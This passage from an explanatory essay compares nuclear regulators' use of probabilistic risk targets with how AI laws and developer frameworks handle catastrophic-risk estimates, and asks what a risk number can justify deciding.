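If 1,500 attacks succeed, the result will be consistent with the simulated experts' forecast but not with the human experts' forecast. The trend will still have given a closer estimate than the simulated experts did, so the risk model will have added nothing. If 5,000 attacks succeed, only the human experts' forecast will be consistent with the result.

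If the 90% ranges for all nine scenarios are accurate, about one result should still fall outside its range by chance. Three or more would do so only about 5% of the time if the scenarios were independent, so three misses would be a reasonable definition of failure. But one new AI system could affect several scenarios, so a second year of misses would be more convincing.

The analyst could also test how the mix of victims changes. In the cyber study, AI increases the number of gangs that attack small companies but hardly changes the number that attack large ones, so small companies should make up a growing share of victims. If the reporting rate for each company size stays the same from year to year, missing reports won't affect whether that share appears to rise or fall. The analyst would have to count data thefts as well as attacks that lock files, because Murray and colleagues note that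 the ransomware group Cl0p increasingly steals data without locking files. The prediction would fail if small companies' share of victims fell for two years in a row.

Forecasters could explain away almost any result by pointing to better defenses or new AI systems. To prevent this, they would have to publish their assumptions about both along with the forecast. If the assumptions held but the forecast was wrong, that would count against the estimates. If the assumptions turned out wrong every year, the estimates might still be sound, but the model would be of little use for predicting damage.

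## What a risk number may be used to decide

Regulators must make decisions about rare disasters long before anyone can check the probability estimates against experience. In 1979 the NRC told its staff not to use the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities as the main basis for any decision. Over the next two decades, the agency worked out which decisions a probability could support and how much weight to give that probability.

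### The safety goals

Before 1975, American regulators judged a reactor by whether it could withstand a list of specified accidents under pessimistic assumptions. This approach, which engineers call deterministic, did not estimate the remaining risk. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators did not directly address how safe is safe enough.

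The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of expert advisers, drafted an answer in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Most of its rules had both an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower goal to aim for. For large-scale melting of the fuel, the goal was one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

The committee set separate limits on melts and large releases of radioactivity. It thought it would be difficult to show with very high confidence that melts were much rarer than one in 10,000, because sabotage, earthquakes and other events could cause multiple failures. (Von Hippel had expressed a similar doubt in his dissent from the Lewis report.) The second limit, on the chance that a melt leads to a large release, meant that public safety did not depend entirely on preventing melts.

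The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that would kill many people at once. It raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people counted as about 4,000 deaths.

The NRC adopted its final safety goals in 1986. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and their risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The agency gave these goals numerical form in two objectives:

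- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Each year, about five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents and about two in 1,000 died of cancer. The objectives allow a thousandth of each rate, which is a yearly risk of about five in 10 million for early death and two in a million for cancer.

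Checking a plant against these figures requires a Level 3 analysis, the least precise kind. The NRC therefore uses two substitute targets, a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor-year and a frequency of large early releases below one in 100,000. A plant exactly at the core damage target meets the cancer objective if core damage would give the average nearby resident less than a 2% chance of fatal cancer.

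The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one in 20,000 would have met the core damage target, but the average of the plant studies published by 1983, one in 3,300, would have missed it. A plant that missed the target did not have to close. Travers (2001) reminded the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the safety goal policy "was not a regulation". The policy mainly influenced the analyses that the NRC uses to decide whether to order improvements at existing plants.

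### Risk-informed decisions

In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of probabilistic risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. Analysts could use it to argue for adding requirements or for removing needlessly strict ones. The agency said the method should complement the deterministic approach and support defense in depth.

The NRC calls this policy "risk-informed". Under a risk-based policy, the decision would depend only on the calculated number, so an owner could remove any safeguard as long as the total stayed below the limit.

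The difference is clearest when an owner wants to change a plant in a way that needs the agency's approval. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets out five principles for such changes. The change should comply with existing rules (unless the owner is asking for an exemption), be consistent with defense in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, and raise the risk only slightly if at all. The owner should also monitor its effects. Only the limit on added risk has numbers attached:

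| Calculated increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1 million | Considers the change, with no need to calculate the plant's total |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose the plant with two generators wants to take one out of service for two weeks a year while the reactor keeps running. With both available, the core damage frequency from a grid failure is one in 100,000. With one out, only the other generator and the cable from the neighboring plant remain:

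0.04 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0002 per reactor-year

Two weeks at this higher rate add about seven in a million:

(0.0002 − 0.00001) × 2/52 ≈ 0.000007

This falls in the middle row. One day a year would add about one in 2 million, which falls in the top row.

If operators in a plant without power fail to connect the cable 30% of the time instead of 10%, the increase triples to about two in 100,000, and the proposal moves to the bottom row. The risk with one generator out is still 20 times the risk with both working, because the operators' failure rate multiplies both risks. The ratio is a relative estimate, so an error in that rate doesn't affect it, but the increase is an absolute estimate and is only as accurate as the numbers used to calculate it.

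For this reason the NRC also considers things the calculation may miss. For example, a reviewer could object that the plant would depend on a single machine for two weeks, and ask for a portable generator on site. The guide says the NRC could in theory have let owners drop every measure not needed for adequate protection, but chose a more restrictive policy because of the uncertainties and because new safety issues kept emerging even in a mature industry.

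The NRC describes two ways to stay confident when an estimate is uncertain: require a larger safety margin, or improve the risk model until a smaller margin is enough. AI developers can't yet improve their risk models much, which is an argument for larger margins.

### Calculating to the target

Any numerical target gives analysts a reason to keep recalculating until the result is low enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists gave the example of Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same owner and Westinghouse design. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely than Sequoyah to have an accident. After some recalculations, the estimate fell to only twice as likely.

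The original figure may have been wrong, so this doesn't prove that anyone was aiming for a more favorable answer. But a change of that size could easily move a proposal from one row of the NRC's table to another. The group also argued that the backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors had been much less reliable in practice than it was in the risk assessments.

The NRC's guide answers part of this criticism. It calls the lines between its categories "intentionally blurry", and the closer a result is to a line, the more intensive the review, so an owner gains little by landing just under one. The guide also provides for tracking cumulative changes, which makes it harder to divide one large increase in risk into ten small ones.

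Closer scrutiny of estimates near the threshold is less likely to catch one that is far too low. TEPCO's one-in-a-million figure for Fukushima was well below the American target because it left out tsunamis and every other external hazard. The guide says an analysis should cover all such hazards or show that the missing ones would not affect the decision, but analysts can do this only for hazards they know about.

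The guide is stricter when plant owners approve their own changes. They must treat the guideline limits as exact and submit any change that exceeds them to the NRC. This case is more relevant to AI because AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether a system is safe enough to release.

On March 25, 2026, the NRC announced a new licensing rule, Part 53, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Risk calculations were largely complementary under the older rules, but Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* explains that they are central under Part 53, where applicants also propose their own risk measures and objectives. This gives applicants more room to choose a favorable measure. The rule still has some fixed requirements, including a radiation dose limit for specified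 accidents and defense in depth, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

### What AI rules ask for

None of the main AI rules sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring an estimate. Developers can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. By signing it, developers of the most advanced models agree to model each systemic risk, estimate its probability and severity, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable.

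The code lets developers express the estimate in words, so a rating such as "moderate" can be enough. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, normally as tiers of model capability, and may add risk estimates to these criteria. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that there is no consensus on what they are.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law doesn't specify a minimum probability for the harm. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but a developer could comply without calculating the probability of harm on that scale.

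The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It gave no figure for "unreasonable". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

The White House accord of September 2026 contains commitments on auditing and internal controls. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedure but, without an agreed method, can't easily tell whether the company's risk estimate is right.

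### What the companies state

In the frameworks they published in 2025, the three leading developers relied on capability thresholds and described the remaining risk in words.

| Developer | What triggers stronger safeguards | How the company describes the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds tied to "AI Safety Levels" | "Very low, but not completely negligible" (its October 2025 report on sabotage by its models) |
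| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" | The company reviews whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough |

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a far higher threshold than California's. But it describes likelihood in words rather than numbers, and someone could reasonably call either one in 1,000 or one in a million "very low".

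MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay, made this complaint from experience. Its author used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, where companies routinely estimate the risk that remains after all precautions. He knew of no major AI lab that had published "anything remotely resembling a concrete estimate" of that risk. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous.)

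Capability thresholds are easier to check than risk thresholds. But Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk model and can't replace the model's result. The same score could mean a small or a large risk, depending on how many people want to misuse the system.

### Should AI have risk thresholds?

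*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push risk above that level. The company would mostly rely on the resulting capability thresholds to make decisions. The risk threshold would inform where the company sets those thresholds but not strictly determine them, because current risk estimates are too unreliable.

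A common measure of risk helps a company set consistent limits. Without one, it might allow far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons and never notice. Committing to a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to accept a higher risk after seeing the estimate.

Other industries offer little help in choosing the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found acceptable levels ranging from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. What the limit covers matters as much as the number. American rules for rocket launches used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. Risks would also add up if a limit applied to each AI developer separately. If ten developers each stay just below one in 10,000 per year,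 the total could be close to one in 1,000.

When a risk already exists without AI, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to count only the increase that AI causes. But the size of that increase depends on the baseline a company chooses. If the baseline includes the systems it expects competitors to release, its own may seem to add almost no risk. Every company could reason this way and excuse its own risk by pointing to the others.

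Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, raise the more fundamental objection that companies have taken a decision that belongs to the public. They are concerned mainly with military uses of AI. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and society should decide whether to accept it.

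Khlaaf and West also argue that AI companies have adopted the terms of safety engineering without their substance. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a limit set in advance. They criticize Google DeepMind's framework for describing a safety case as a way to determine a target. They compare this with safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective system may fail when needed. Level 1 allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases, and level 4 allows at most 0.01%.

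That standard is hard to apply to AI safeguards. The four safeguards in the earlier example, which each miss 5% of dangerous requests, would together do better than level 4 requires if they failed independently. But if a fifth of each one's misses had a shared cause, they would be on the border between levels 1 and 2. Khlaaf and West make a good case that the public should choose the limit, but choosing one doesn't show whether a system meets it.

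A limit on individual risk could also permit a catastrophe. Starr suggested an upper bound of about one death per 10,000 people per year for nuclear power. A technology with a one in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone would meet that bound, because each person's yearly risk would be one in 10,000. The NRC's objective for early deaths has the same gap, though at a much lower level of risk. An AI limit would therefore need to account for how many people could die at once, as the Advisory Committee's extra weighting did.

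Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine fixed requirements for the most unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks. They suggest the same for AI. In one version of their proposal, developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Most of the authors work at SaferAI, which develops such models, but their finding agrees with the NRC's practice.

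Fixed requirements are the harder half to supply. An engineer can show from the laws of physics that a pipe will hold a given pressure, but nobody can yet show that a large language model will never help with a given crime. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, a regulator could set fixed requirements for what the company does, such as requiring that outside testers attack the complete set of safeguards before release.

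Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of existential risk from AI too unreliable to guide policy. The MIRI essay takes nearly the opposite view. It recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton would have left the Manhattan Project if the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction is 5% to 10%, depending on how the survey asked the question. Even the skeptics' estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, 0.12%, was 400 times Compton's limit.

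If any of these estimates is roughly right, the risk is too high by Compton's standard, and a more precise estimate would not change the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a survey of guesses is not evidence that even the lowest one is roughly right.

### Four uses, by the Lewis group's test

Lewis and colleagues wanted the NRC to rely on absolute probabilities only where it had adequate data. They said that elsewhere analysts could still calculate bounds or use the trees to find out how an accident might unfold, and should state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable".

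**Ranking safeguards** passes this test most easily, because many errors cancel out. For example, an error in the number of attackers affects the estimated benefit of every safeguard equally. But the analyst still has to get the links between steps right. In the earlier five-step attack example, nearly all the successes came from the skilled half of the attackers. A filter that stopped every unskilled attacker would halve the number of attackers but prevent only about 0.03% of the successful attacks. A model that treated all attackers alike would rank this filter far too high.

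**Comparing AI systems** works similarly if the systems have similar users and safeguards. A developer might estimate with some confidence that a new system carries 20% more risk than the last one, without knowing how high either risk is. But five successive 20% increases would raise the risk to about 2.5 times its original level, even though no single increase looked large. The NRC tracks cumulative changes for this reason, and a developer could do the same by comparing each new system with a fixed older one. The comparison is also unreliable if the new system can do something dangerous that the risk model doesn't include.

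**Setting a limit** requires a value judgment that data cannot supply. Koessler and colleagues propose that developers turn the limit into a capability threshold, which does require data, such as how many people would attempt an attack. Suppose a government will accept a one in 1,000 yearly chance that AI causes a deliberate epidemic. If one person a year would try to cause one, the AI may add up to one in 1,000 to that person's chance of success. If 100 people would try, it may add only one in 100,000 to each person's chance.

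No practical trial could check either figure. If 300 participants attempted the whole task with harmless substitutes and none succeeded, that would rule out only success rates above about 1%. The developer would have to set the threshold at an easier step, such as solving problems in the laboratory, and leave a wide margin. The calculation is still useful because the developer must state how many attackers it expects. But the answer could be wrong by a factor of 100, which supports using it as only one input in setting the threshold.

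A risk estimate should not be used to **declare a system safe**. That decision requires an absolute estimate of the total risk, including the scenarios that the analysts left out, and the data for this don't exist for most catastrophic AI risks. An estimate can more easily justify holding a system back, because a lower bound above the limit is enough to show that the risk is too high.

Using risk estimates only to stop releases would give companies a reason to avoid producing them or to make them too low. A regulator could address the first problem by requiring an estimate from every developer. To reduce bias, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and ask a different one about each step, from planning a biological attack to releasing the pathogen. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily adjust the overall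 estimate to reach a desired result. But each assessor would still need to know which earlier steps the attacker had completed. Otherwise, multiplying their probabilities could give an estimate that is far too low.
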